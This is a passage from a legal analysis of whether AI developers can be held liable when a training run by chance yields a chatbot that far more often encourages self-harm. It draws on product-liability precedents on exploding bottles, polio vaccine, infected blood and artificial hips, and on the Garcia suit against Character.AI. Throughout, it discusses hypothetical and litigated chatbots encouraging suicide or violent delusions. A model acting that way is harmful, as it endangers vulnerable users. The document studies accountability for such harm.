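For an unlucky run, the result would depend on how the developer worded its warning. If the developer warned that about one crisis conversation in a million may go badly, the released model was a hundred times as dangerous as users had reason to expect, and the family would have a strong claim. If it warned only that the chatbot can make mistakes, jurors would have no figure to compare with the model's record. A developer might even warn that one training run in ten turns out badly and that it can't tell which kind it has released. A user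 who accepted that risk could hardly claim to be surprised. So although contractual disclaimers don't defeat Geistfeld's warranty, a broad enough warning could largely do so, unless courts require specific warnings.

The remedy also goes against the trend in many states. Clune (2024) reports that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of the risk-utility test, largely because critics find the expectations test vague and doubt that juries can apply it properly.

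The consumer expectations test also doesn't work well for people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a victim of a weapon made from fertilizer sued the fertilizer's manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victim couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A chatbot that encourages a user's violent delusions can likewise injure someone who has never seen its warnings. Ramakrishnan suggests that a test based on everyone's legitimate safety expectations would be fairer, but doubts that courts or legislatures are very willing to make the change.

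### Comparing the model with its siblings

Comparing a training run with its siblings avoids most of the perfection tax. In the hypothetical case, a typical model causes about one harm a month, which is normal among its siblings, while the unlucky model causes about 100. The developer would be strictly liable for a model that turned out abnormally dangerous, but would face only a design claim over the risk that remains when a run goes normally.

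This standard also makes causation a matter of arithmetic. In a civil case the plaintiff generally has to show that a fact is more likely than not, which Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expresses as a likelihood above 50 percent. The share of a bad model's harms that a typical model would have avoided is:

avoidable share = (bad model's rate of harm − typical rate) ÷ bad model's rate of harm

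For the hypothetical model, this share is (100 − 1) ÷ 100, or 99 percent, so almost any family could show that the bad run probably caused their loss. The share exceeds half only if the bad model is more than twice as dangerous as a typical one. Researchers have often measured much smaller differences. Among Chang and colleagues' models, the one-in-forty bad run would fail in 60 percent of answers, compared with 53 percent for a typical run, so only 7 of every 60 failures, or about 12 percent, would be due to the bad run. If injuries followed the same pattern, no single victim could prove causation this way.

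A court would also have to decide how much worse than a typical run a model must be to count as defective. Falling below the median can't be enough, since about half of all runs do. When runs split into two groups, as in some of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, there may be no typical run. The comparison also requires other runs of the same training process, which the developer of a large model may never have done, and even repeating the same seed doesn't reproduce the original model. California's jury instruction refers to "typical units", and a judge would have to stretch those words to cover models that the developer never sold and perhaps never made.

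The comparison has another odd result, because it measures each developer against its own record. Suppose the developer improves its recipe until a typical model causes 0.1 harms a month and even an unlucky one causes only 10, while a competitor's recipe reliably produces models that cause 100. The first developer's unlucky model is defective and the competitor's models aren't, although they are ten times as dangerous. Manufacturing law already works this way for ordinary goods, since it holds each maker to its own design and relies on design law to deal with the competitor.

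### The recipe as the design

The family could instead accept that the model came out as the recipe allowed, and argue that the recipe itself was a defective design. On this reading, the design includes the known spread of results. The developer chose a process that produces a dangerous model one time in ten, and every user received a copy of the dangerous model it produced. Developers can know that runs vary, so the danger is foreseeable.

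Sharkey argues that product law can handle such claims because a plaintiff can cite the developer's choice of settings, its cleaning of the training data and its testing of the model. No one needs to trace a harmful answer through billions of weights, because courts can ask which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In *Untangling AI Liability*, posted in February 2026, Abraham and Sharkey add that the opacity of AI is no obstacle when liability depends on outcomes, as they say it does under the design-defect test. They would still choose among negligence, product liability and other rules depending on the AI's use and the type of harm.

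Sharkey's approach is particularly useful when two firms have shaped the model. In a 2019 case that Sharkey discusses, the US Supreme Court considered whether the maker of equipment such as pumps must warn about asbestos parts that someone else adds later. The justices split six to three, but both sides asked who was best placed to give the warning. A similar question arises when a deployer fine-tunes a model and gets an unlucky copy. The deployer can test that copy most easily, since the developer may never see it. The developer is probably better placed to know, and to warn, that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

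Ramakrishnan replies that the word "design" doesn't fit much of what can go wrong. A developer designs a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. If those instructions tell the model to please the user above all, a plaintiff can sensibly propose different ones. But a model's weights are "discovered rather than designed". When a model has good instructions and a hidden tendency to do harm, the complaint is really that the developer tested it too little before release. Asking the jury about the cost of "an alternative design" is then confusing or, at best, a roundabout way to ask how much testing was reasonable. Ramakrishnan accepts Sharkey's point that such choices can support a product claim, but objects that framing them as product defects distorts their significance.

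This reply is stronger for an unlucky run than for a poorly chosen dataset, because nobody chose these particular weights over better ones the way somebody chose the dataset. The developer did choose how to train, how thoroughly to test and whether to release. But if the family calls a better version of those choices an alternative design, they are describing greater care rather than a different design.

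They may still have a real alternative to offer. Some changes to a recipe make bad runs rarer, as the added safety examples seem to have done for the Turkish model *ufakzeka-1*. An expert might show that a similar change would have cut the chatbot developer's unlucky runs from one in ten to one in a hundred. The expected number of harms would then fall from 10.9 a month to about 2 (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99). The jury would weigh that reduction against the cost of the change and any loss of usefulness. Another possible alternative is to train several siblings and release the safest.

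The developer would measure the risk by its recipe, which causes 11 harms a month on average, and the family would measure it by this model, which caused 100. The Restatement favours the family, because section 2(b) refers to risks "posed by the product", and the developer released the model. But if the recipe is the design, it is natural to judge it by its average. The risk that the jury considers could therefore differ about ninefold, depending on which measure applies. Courts have rarely had to consider this issue for ordinary goods, whose makers can usually inspect the design before producing anything.

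Against a design claim, the developer could also argue that chance rather than the design caused the death, because the same recipe produces a safe model nine times in ten. Against a manufacturing claim, it would argue that it followed its design exactly. If a court accepted both arguments, the family would have no claim, although someone hurt by the one bad bottle in ten thousand would recover damages. The first argument is weaker. If a recipe foreseeably fails one time in ten and a reasonable change would have prevented most of those failures, it makes little sense to blame a failure on chance alone. But if no reasonable change was available, the design claim probably fails and the family bears the loss, at least in states that require proof of a reasonable alternative design.

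A failed design claim can also damage a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 decision in which a California appeals court held that a jury couldn't find General Motors negligent in designing its Blazer if it found the design wasn't defective. A family whose real complaint is poor testing might therefore do better not to raise design at all.

### Inferring a defect from the failure

The malfunction doctrine avoids the choice between manufacturing and design defects. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lets a jury infer a defect if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of causes other than a defect present at the time of sale. The plaintiff doesn't have to identify the specific flaw. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article about the then-new Restatement, plaintiffs in every jurisdiction can prove a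 defect without saying which type it is.

This suits an unlucky run, because its flaw doesn't fit neatly into either type. An older distinction in Henderson (1973), *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices*, supports a similar conclusion. A manufacturer makes a conscious design choice when it knows about a danger and accepts it, perhaps to keep the price down. An inadvertent design error is a flaw the designers overlooked, which makes the product fail by the manufacturer's own standards. Henderson thought courts could judge inadvertent errors much as they judge manufacturing defects, but were poorly equipped to redo a conscious trade-off in which each change affects many others.

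A developer that releases an unlucky model has usually made both an inadvertent error and a conscious choice. The flaw looks inadvertent because the developer didn't know about these dangerous weights and wouldn't have wanted them. But the developer may have known that runs vary and decided that one run and a limited set of tests were enough, which would be a conscious trade-off between cost and safety. Henderson's distinction would support a malfunction claim over the model itself, and would make a court more cautious about a claim that the developer should have paid for more runs.

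Whether the failure itself is good evidence of an unlucky run depends on how different the runs are. In the hypothetical case, one run in ten is unlucky before anyone sees a harmful answer. After a single conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm, the probability becomes:

(0.1 × 100) ÷ (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 10 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 92 percent

One terrible transcript would then be strong evidence. But if one run in forty under a recipe fails 60 percent of the time and the rest fail 53 percent of the time, one failure raises the probability of an unlucky run only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. The jury might still infer a defect, because section 3 also covers flaws that every run shares.

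Courts limit the malfunction doctrine in ways that affect AI. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Judge Porter, 2026), a federal appeals court considered the case of a woman who said the airbags of her 2002 Ford Explorer had inflated for no reason as she drove in the Virgin Islands in 2016. The car's control module had recorded neither the crash nor the airbags' deployment. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. The court ruled that she couldn't use the doctrine because the car was still available for inspection, though it acknowledged that other courts disagree about this limit. It found her evidence too weak in any case, since the car was 14 years old and had gone through three owners, several accidents and many repairs.

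A chatbot's age would not matter as the car's did, because weights don't wear out. If the developer hasn't released a new version, the model that answered the user is the one it put on the market. The family would still have to rule out changes by others, such as a deployer's fine-tuning or system prompt.

The inspection rule would be a more serious obstacle. The weights probably still exist on the developer's computers, so the developer would say that the family can examine the product. The family would answer that nobody can find the flaw by reading billions of numbers. The court rejected a similar argument in *Coates*, where the driver said that missing crash data amounted to destruction of the product. Porter replied that other sources of evidence remained. A model also provides another source of evidence, because an expert can put the same question to it thousands of times. A court following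 this reasoning would probably expect the family to run such tests before relying on the doctrine. The family could rely on it more easily if the developer had deleted the weights.

Warnings could also weaken a malfunction claim. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that a court rejected such a claim because the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. A developer that tells users its chatbot occasionally gives harmful answers will make the same argument. The argument seems fair if the model fails as often as the developer warned, but much weaker if it fails a hundred times as often. But to show that the model fails more often than the developer warned, the family would need evidence of failure rates, which the malfunction doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

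Texas is again stricter. In a separate 2004 opinion in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Hecht wrote that Texas allows circumstantial proof of a defect in certain cases, but that section 3 doesn't accurately describe the state's law.

### A malfunction rule for negligence

The malfunction doctrine grew out of an older negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Porter traces that rule to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court let the jury infer that the warehouse owner had been careless. Ramakrishnan proposes bringing a version of the malfunction doctrine back into negligence law to deal with AI.

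If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the case would go to the jury, which could find the developer careless without expert testimony or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of clearly flawed behavior, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, the model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Under the second, the model violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet either definition. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful.

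Ramakrishnan justifies the rule by arguing that such an egregious failure suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The rule would also help families who can't find an independent expert, since many specialists have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. And it would cover cases that product law doesn't, such as harm from a model that a company uses internally but never sells.

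This inference is least reliable for an unlucky run. A developer may have tested its model as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask and still have missed a failure that occurs once in 10,000 crisis conversations. The jury could find from the developer's test records that it hadn't been careless. The rule would relieve the family of the first step in proving carelessness, but would not make a careful developer pay for bad luck. Ramakrishnan is open to a stricter rule for the most egregious malfunctions, and thinks "strict liability for design defects" would describe that rule more accurately than "strict liability for manufacturing defects".

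### Judging the developers

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, would move the court's attention from the model to the people who made it. He argues that product law treats an AI system as a self-contained object and plays down the human work behind it. Developers make their choices before training begins, and the computer then produces the model without further intervention. If they don't like the result, they adjust the settings or the data and train another model, in a search that Choi calls "tedious and unpredictable". On this account, chance comes into play between two sets of human decisions, and a court can examine both what the developers did before the run and how they judged the result.

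Choi considers it a legal fiction that a product can be at fault separately from its makers. The fiction may still be useful for goods that are final when they leave the factory, but Choi worries that it encourages AI companies to release a model and disclaim responsibility for what happens next.

Sharkey answers that product law has never ignored human decisions, since production errors and design choices are both human. Sharkey also cites Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who argue that it is better to look for fault in the product than in the maker's practices, because judging practices means looking back at what is conventional. If most developers train a large model only once, a court that judged them by current practice would find nothing wrong with a single run, even if the model was plainly dangerous.

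The standard of care determines how much following industry practice protects the developer. Choi explains that under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry takes too few precautions, but that developers needn't adopt research that isn't yet well established in practice. The family could argue that one run was too few even if every competitor also did only one. The developer would reply that methods for predicting how much runs vary are still experimental. Courts hold doctors and lawyers to a standard of customary care instead, and find them liable only if they depart from accepted practice in their field. If that standard applied to developers and a single run was the custom, the family would probably lose unless the developer had neglected customary tests.

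Choi considers strict liability most appropriate for the immediate future because society doesn't yet depend on AI as it does on medicine or ordinary software. Later, courts could adopt customary care where experts disagree and reasonable care where they agree.

In any negligence case the family must also prove that the carelessness made a difference. If the developer skipped a test, they must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about this, as they have been in other fields. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. That reasoning would help a family whose developer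 skipped a test for encouragement of self-harm, but not one whose developer ran every reasonable test and still released the one bad model in ten. The second family would need strict liability of the kind Choi proposes for now, or a court willing to compare the model with its siblings.

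## How courts treated vaccines, blood and other goods that came out wrong by chance

Courts have long heard cases in which a manufacturer followed its normal process and its product still injured someone. A factory missed a crack in a bottle, a virus survived the treatment meant to kill it, or a blood donor carried an infection that no test could find. The courts considered three questions that also apply to an unlucky training run: whether a whole batch can have a manufacturing defect, whether a maker is excused if nobody could have found the flaw, and whether failures count as part of the design if the maker knows that its process sometimes goes wrong.

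### Exploding bottles

The exploding soda bottle comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded in her hand, cutting through nerves and muscles. The bottles had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours. Another employee threw away the broken glass, so no expert could examine it. According to a later history of the dispute, also called *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, she received $42.60 in workers' compensation before a jury awarded her $2,900.

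Escola could not point to any careless act by the bottler, so she relied entirely on *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. The bottler answered that it regulated the pressure and inspected its bottles by eye. An engineer from the glass manufacturer testified that his company tested about one new bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch for a minute. The normal pressure in a Coca-Cola bottle was under 50. He called the tests "pretty near" infallible.

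This evidence counted against the bottler, because the bottler refilled used bottles without testing them again. The California Supreme Court reasoned that if such tests were impractical, the bottler should not reuse the bottles. The jury could therefore infer negligence. The majority assumed that proper care would have caught the problem, so it did not hold a careful bottler liable for bad luck.

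Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the inference of negligence. Jurors could reject even strong evidence that a bottler had been careful, so bottlers already faced something close to strict liability, and Traynor thought courts should impose it openly. He wrote that injuries from defective products may strike haphazardly, but the risk is constant and the manufacturer can insure against it. That argument also applies to an unlucky training run, although a developer that trains one large model a year can't predict its losses as well as a bottler that sells millions of bottles.

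In 1995 Germany's Federal Supreme Court considered a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded. The factory had inspected its bottles in seven different ways, with the latest technology, but had missed a very fine crack in this one. The court still found the bottle defective. It reasoned that consumers expect a bottle to have no damage that could make it explode, even if nobody can detect the damage. *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court judgment on infected blood, recounts the case.

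### Can a whole batch have a manufacturing defect?

In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold a new polio vaccine that gave some children polio. Cutter grew the poliovirus on monkey kidney tissue and used formaldehyde to inactivate it, but some of the virus survived. According to Time's *Cutter in Court*, the US Public Health Service presumed that vaccine from six batches had caused the disease, and tightened its "hit-or-miss" testing methods. Polio paralyzed both of Anne Gottsdanker's legs and severely disabled Randy Phipps's left arm, and their families sued Cutter.

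The jurors attached a written explanation to their verdict. They had considered negligence first and concluded that Cutter was not negligent, "either directly or by inference". But they felt they had "no alternative" to finding that Cutter had broken an implied warranty, a promise of quality that the law reads into a sale. They awarded the two children $139,000 and their parents $8,300.

In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict against Cutter. California already let people sue a food manufacturer for breach of an implied warranty even if they had not bought the food from it. The judges saw no reason to treat a vaccine manufacturer more leniently, since the digestive system can reject some poisons but the body has less defence against an injection. Cutter pointed out that its printed directions described the vaccine as meeting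 government requirements. But the directions also said that formaldehyde had inactivated the virus, so they did not warn anyone that it was live.

In the older cases, the closest match to a training run is a batch of vaccine. Cutter made many batches by the same process, which sometimes left live virus behind, and each failure made every dose in that batch suspect. The judges found it enough that the vaccine contained live virus and caused polio, and did not ask whether the children's doses were worse than others from the same batch. By the same reasoning, users of an unlucky model should not lose their claims just because they all received the same weights.

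Cutter also argued that strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The judges thought this argument might have merit if a medicine failed to cure a disease or a vaccine failed to prevent one, but they gave it little weight when the vaccine caused the disease it was designed to prevent. Similarly, a chatbot might fail to talk a user out of suicide or might encourage it, and Cutter's argument would give the developer more protection in the first case.

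The decision is weaker authority on the type of defect, because the judges never had to name one. Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, argues that the drafters of section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability, did not think in terms of types either and instead judged a product by how it performed. Under that approach, a gun that fires without anyone touching the trigger is defective, and no one needs to establish whether the flaw came from its manufacture or its design. By 1969, when the California Court of Appeal heard another polio vaccine case, strict liability in tort had replaced the warranty, but the vaccine maker was still liable without proof of carelessness.

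Texas courts did distinguish the types of defect when they considered a flaw that many or all of a company's products shared. Wiley Grinnell began smoking in 1952, developed lung cancer and died. His family claimed, among other things, that the American Tobacco Company's cigarettes had a manufacturing defect because they contained pesticide residue. The company admitted this but replied that every cigarette maker fumigates its tobacco, that some residue always remains, and that the family's complaint was really about the design.

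In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), a great deal depended on whether the residue was classed as a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the family's design claims because no reasonably safer cigarette design existed. It rejected their claims about warnings to the extent that the general dangers of smoking were common knowledge in 1952. Neither obstacle applied to a manufacturing defect, which smokers don't anticipate. The court ruled that the residue "could be a manufacturing defect, not a design defect", even if it was in every cigarette, because the company had not intended it as an ingredient. It let the claim go forward without deciding whether the residue had contributed to the cancer.

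American Tobacco chose to fumigate its tobacco and knew that residue remained, but the court still treated the residue as a departure from the company's plans. A developer similarly chooses a training recipe knowing that its runs vary, so the ruling would help the family of a chatbot user in Texas, where the rules on proof are otherwise unfavourable to them.

But if the test is only whether the developer intended the danger, Geistfeld's objection applies, because weaknesses that every run shares would also be manufacturing defects. The Texas Supreme Court also said that precautions could have eliminated the residue, and that an industry-wide failure to take them was no excuse. If no known training recipe makes every run come out well, that part of the court's reasoning doesn't apply to AI training.

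The developer's best answer to both cases is that live virus and pesticide are separate substances. A laboratory can find them, and anyone can describe the same vaccine or cigarette without them. An unlucky run has no foreign ingredient. All of its weights came from the process the developer intended, and nobody can remove the bad part and show the jury the product that should have been there. The family can describe the flaw only by comparing the model's behaviour with that of other models or with a stated limit. A crack in a bottle is not an ingredient either, and courts readily treated cracks as defects, but they knew exactly what an uncracked bottle looked like.

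### Does it matter that nobody could find the flaw?

Frances Cunningham said she caught hepatitis from a blood transfusion in an Illinois hospital in 1960. The hospital argued that medical science could not detect the virus in blood. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court called the possibility of detection "of absolutely no moment". Section 402A applies even to a seller that has taken all possible care, and such a seller would still miss an undetectable flaw. Excusing the hospital on that ground would therefore have made liability depend on negligence.

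The judges pointed out that courts already held food sellers liable for defects they had no practical way to detect. A clam that carries typhoid looks healthy, and its seller would have to examine every clam under a microscope to find the infection. Canned meat may also be bad, but opening each can to check would leave nothing to sell. The court ruled that Cunningham's complaint, if true, was enough for strict liability. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court did not decide whether the hospital's blood had infected her.

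The hospital also relied on an official comment to section 402A that exempts some "unavoidably unsafe" products. The comment's example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that always killed. The Illinois Supreme Court limited the exemption to products that are dangerous even when pure, and held that infected blood is impure.

A chatbot developer would say that harmful answers are like the side effects of the rabies vaccine, since every chatbot gives some. That comparison is fair for the hypothetical typical model but much less persuasive for the unlucky one. If a sibling model is just as useful and causes one harm a month, 99 of the unlucky model's 100 monthly harms are not an unavoidable part of having the chatbot. The developer could still reply that it could not avoid the *chance* of a bad run with its recipe.

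By the court's own count, about 25 state legislatures had already taken the opposite position on blood. California had declared in 1955 that distributing blood was a service and not a sale. Cutter argued that this law covered its polio vaccine because the culture used to grow the virus contained horse serum, but the appeals court rejected the argument.

Illinois soon followed the other states. Its statute took effect on July 2, 1971, according to one Illinois Appellate Court decision. In a later case, the same court explained that the legislature had acted partly because of *Cunningham*. The plaintiff in that later case, Michael Hill, said he had caught hepatitis from a transfusion in 1972, and the trial judge had dismissed his claim because the new law barred strict liability. Most states eventually passed "blood-shield" statutes of this kind.

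Oldham (1972), in *Strict Product Liability*, thought the court itself should have given hospitals a defense, because blood was an unavoidably unsafe product that society needed. A hospital would have escaped liability by showing that it and its supplier had taken reasonable care to choose healthy donors. The equivalent for AI would excuse a developer that chose its data and training recipe carefully. This would largely turn strict liability back into negligence, which the Illinois judges had refused to do. The history suggests that a legislature can openly protect an industry it considers essential, but not that courts will do so by changing what counts as a defect.

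English courts considered the question under the European product liability directive of 1985, which a 2024 directive is now replacing. Under the 1985 rules, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account. A group of 114 people sued in the High Court of Justice over hepatitis C they had caught from blood since March 1988. Doctors had known since at least the 1970s that some blood carried the infection, and they thought that between 1 and 3 percent of blood in Britain did. The blood service did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

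The National Blood Authority argued that the public was not entitled to expect the unattainable, and could at most expect the service to take all the precautions reasonably open to it. The judge, Burton, rejected this because he thought it amounted to a test of fault. The directive was supposed to spare victims an inquiry into the producer's conduct, yet he had just heard about twenty days of evidence on which tests the service could have introduced and when. In deciding whether the blood was defective, he therefore ignored whether anyone could have avoided the infection, and at what cost.

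The directive has an express development-risk defence, which protects a producer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The authority took "the defect" to mean the infection in the particular bag, but Burton took it to mean the type of defect. On his reading, producers lose the defence once they know, or could find out from accessible research, that some of their products will be defective, even if they can't tell which ones.

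An Amsterdam court had reached a different result in 1999. A patient caught HIV from the blood of a donor who had been infected too recently for any test to detect it. The supplier put the risk at one in a million. Like the other court, the Amsterdam court ruled that the blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV. But it accepted the supplier's development-risk defence, so the supplier did not have to pay.

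Burton's reading would be bad for an AI developer. A developer can know that sibling runs vary, so it couldn't rely on the defence merely because it didn't know this run was unlucky. The defence would be more likely to succeed if the model behaved dangerously in a way nobody had yet observed. Under the Dutch approach, the outcome would depend more on whether any test available at the time could have exposed the problem in the released model.

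Defects are much easier to look for in models than in clams or blood. A food seller often had to destroy the product to examine it, and no hospital could test for a virus that science couldn't yet detect. A developer can question a copy of its model as often as its budget allows without using it up, and what it learns applies to every other copy. If a developer says nobody could have found a defect, it will usually have asked too few questions or the wrong ones, though finding a rare failure may take a very large number of questions. That excuse is therefore weaker for AI, but so is one of the reasons for strict liability, because a family suing over a model has a better chance of proving careless testing than Cunningham had.

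### Does known variation belong to the design?

The parties to the English blood case also argued over the question that would divide a developer and an injured family after an unlucky training run. The patients' lawyers called the infected blood a manufacturing defect, a one-off error in production. The authority's lawyers said that if it was a defect at all, it was a design defect, because the process as designed inevitably led to occasional failures. Academic opinion favoured the patients' view. One Spanish scholar reasoned that the infections were only occasional and that blood has no design.

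The High Court of Justice found neither "manufacturing defect" nor "design defect" a helpful label. The directive doesn't use these categories, and choosing between them would usually mean studying the production process, which both sides agreed was irrelevant. Burton described the alternatives much as they arise for AI. One infected bag of blood in a hundred might be a manufacturing defect, or the inevitable result of a chosen process that can't guarantee a uniform product. Either way, the court had to decide whether that bag was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

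Burton preferred to divide products into standard and non-standard ones. A standard product is what the producer intended and performs as intended. A non-standard product is less safe than the standard one, and that difference causes the injury. The easiest way to tell is to compare the product with others of the same type or series from the same producer. Since about 99 bags in 100 were free of infection, the infected ones were non-standard. This made it much easier to decide whether they were defective, though non-standard products were not automatically defective.

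The authority replied that the infected bag was no different from the rest because every bag carried the same risk. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach". A tyre maker could make the same argument if occasional weak spots in its rubber ruined one tyre in a million. Burton judged the bag by what happened when a patient used it, and 99 bags in 100 would do no harm. He took the same view of an older English criminal case, in which a caterpillar had got into one of three million tins of peas. The caterpillar matched the peas in colour, size, density and weight, and the company was guilty even though its quality control had not been careless.

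An AI developer would make nearly the same argument as the authority. Before training, every run of the hypothetical recipe has the same one-in-ten chance of turning out badly, so the developer would say that the risk is a feature of all its models. Burton's answer applies here too, because after training this model is dangerous and most others would not have been.

However, the comparison that made the blood case simple is hard to make for a chatbot. The result depends on what the court counts as one product and what it compares that product with.

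| What the court compares | Unlucky model | Typical model that gives a rare bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful conversation with other conversations | Non-standard | Non-standard |
| One user's copy with other users' copies | Standard | Standard |
| The released model with models from sibling runs | Non-standard | Standard |

Only the last comparison separates bad luck in training from an ordinary bad answer. The most serious obstacle to treating an unlucky run like an infected bag of blood is that a large model may have no other runs to compare it with, whereas the blood service had supplied about 99 clean bags for every infected one. Training runs also differ by degree, since even the good models in the hypothetical case cause some harm, while a bag is either infected or not.

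If the family lost this argument, they would still have a case in Europe, but they might not in an American state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. Burton would compare a standard product with similar products on the market, taking price and warnings into account, but would not ask what the producer could have done differently. If the released model was far more dangerous than competing chatbots, the family could argue that it was defective without having to propose a better design.

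Warnings could still defeat the claim, though less easily than a developer might hope. Burton accepted that people can't complain of a risk they know about and accept, as they do with alcohol. But doctors had known about infected blood and rarely told their patients, and he refused to suppose that patients expected "a form of Russian roulette". To change patients' expectations, the authority would have needed at least publicity and probably express warnings. Even those might not have been enough, because producers can't exclude their liability under the directive. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes would surely not be enough.

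### Later English cases

Hickinbottom, another judge of the High Court of Justice, later moved away from this approach in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), which concerned an artificial hip whose steel stem had broken three years after the operation. DePuy had repeatedly loaded six stems of a similar model, two for ten million cycles and four for five million, with forces of up to 3.3 kilonewtons, and none had failed. The official standard required five million cycles at up to 2.3 kilonewtons.

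Hickinbottom ruled for DePuy. He stressed that safety is relative, because no medical product is free of risk and regulators approve a device when its benefits to patients as a whole outweigh its risks. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), a summary by a set of barristers, says he rejected the rigid distinction between standard and non-standard products. He also thought a court should first ask whether the product was defective, whereas Burton had begun with the harmful characteristic that caused the injury. He accepted that, in a suitable case, a court could consider how easily the producer might have avoided the problem.

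That last point gives developers an argument that Burton had refused to consider. A judge who followed Hickinbottom could take into account how hard it would have been to prevent or notice a bad run. But the facts of *Wilkes*, where a stem from a well-tested model broke anyway, are closer to a typical chatbot giving one terrible answer than to an unlucky run. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017), a note on the decision, complains that it rejected much of the earlier framework but gave little guidance on what to use instead.

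The 2018 case *Gee v DePuy* was about metal-on-metal artificial hips, all of which shed tiny particles in normal use. Some patients react badly to these particles. Global Compliance News reports that the court found it "untenable" to call the shedding a defect merely because of those reactions. The patients could have won by proving that the hip carried an "abnormal risk" of damage, but they failed to do so. The law firm DAC Beachcroft advised companies outside medicine to take note of the judgment too.

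Asking whether a product's risk is abnormal suits AI better than strictly dividing products into standard and non-standard, because it allows for a normal level of failure. The typical model's rare bad answers would be like the particles that every artificial hip sheds, while the unlucky model's rate of bad answers would be abnormal for its training recipe. But a court that judged the unlucky model against competitors' chatbots might find no defect if those chatbots were just as dangerous.

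### Judging a device by its series

In 2015 the EU's highest court considered products that nobody could sort into good and bad units. Boston Scientific had found that some of its pacemakers and implanted defibrillators might fail, and recommended that doctors replace the pacemakers and deactivate a switch in the defibrillators. Insurers sought to recover the costs of replacement operations but could not show that each replaced device was faulty. The court ruled that if products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the flaw. As Global Compliance News explains, the potential for damage was abnormally high, so patients were entitled to expect a particularly high standard of safety.

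This ruling fits the copies of an unlucky model well. They clearly form a series, and an expert can measure how often they fail by testing any one copy. The family wouldn't have to explain why one conversation went wrong when thousands of others didn't. They would show that every copy had an abnormally high chance of encouraging self-harm, and that the consequences were serious enough to justify high expectations of safety.

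Courts should not extend the ruling from copies of one model to all runs of one recipe. In the hypothetical case, where one run in ten produces a dangerous model, the nine safe models would also count as defective because they belong to a series with a potential defect. The EU court had a good reason to accept suspicion in place of proof, since the only way to be sure that a pacemaker was safe might have been to cut it out of the patient. A court can learn much more about a model by testing it than it could about an implanted pacemaker, so it need not call a model defective just because other runs of the same recipe might be dangerous.

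## Lawsuits and new statutes on AI as a product

An injured family can use these precedents only if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. American judges have begun to accept this for some claims, and the European Union has written it into law. But plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have mostly blamed deliberate design choices and missing warnings, so their cases don't require a court to classify a model that turned out badly by chance.

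### The *Garcia* decision

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He became deeply attached to one of the chatbots and died by suicide ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective.

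The companies argued that the app was a service. Florida follows section 402A, whose examples of products are all physical objects, and courts elsewhere had refused to treat the ideas in video games or Dungeons & Dragons books as products. In 2022, however, a Florida trial judge had treated the Lyft app as a product. Someone hit by a Lyft driver had said that the app distracted the driver, so the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

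The *Garcia* court made the same distinction, ruling that the app was a product for claims about its design but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to what the chatbots had told her son, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected to design choices, since the app didn't confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and its chatbots imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that even if the conversations harmed her son, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

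This distinction is hard to apply to a claim about an unlucky run. An expert can identify a missing age check without reading any conversations, but the flaw in an unlucky model is a tendency to produce certain words, and those words are the main evidence of it. The developer would argue that the family is suing over content, and the family would answer that they object to a failure rate, not an idea. In the hypothetical case, two chatbots with the same features and instructions differ a hundredfold in how often they encourage self-harm, which is a difference in how the system works. *Garcia* doesn't settle whether a claim based on that difference is a claim about content.

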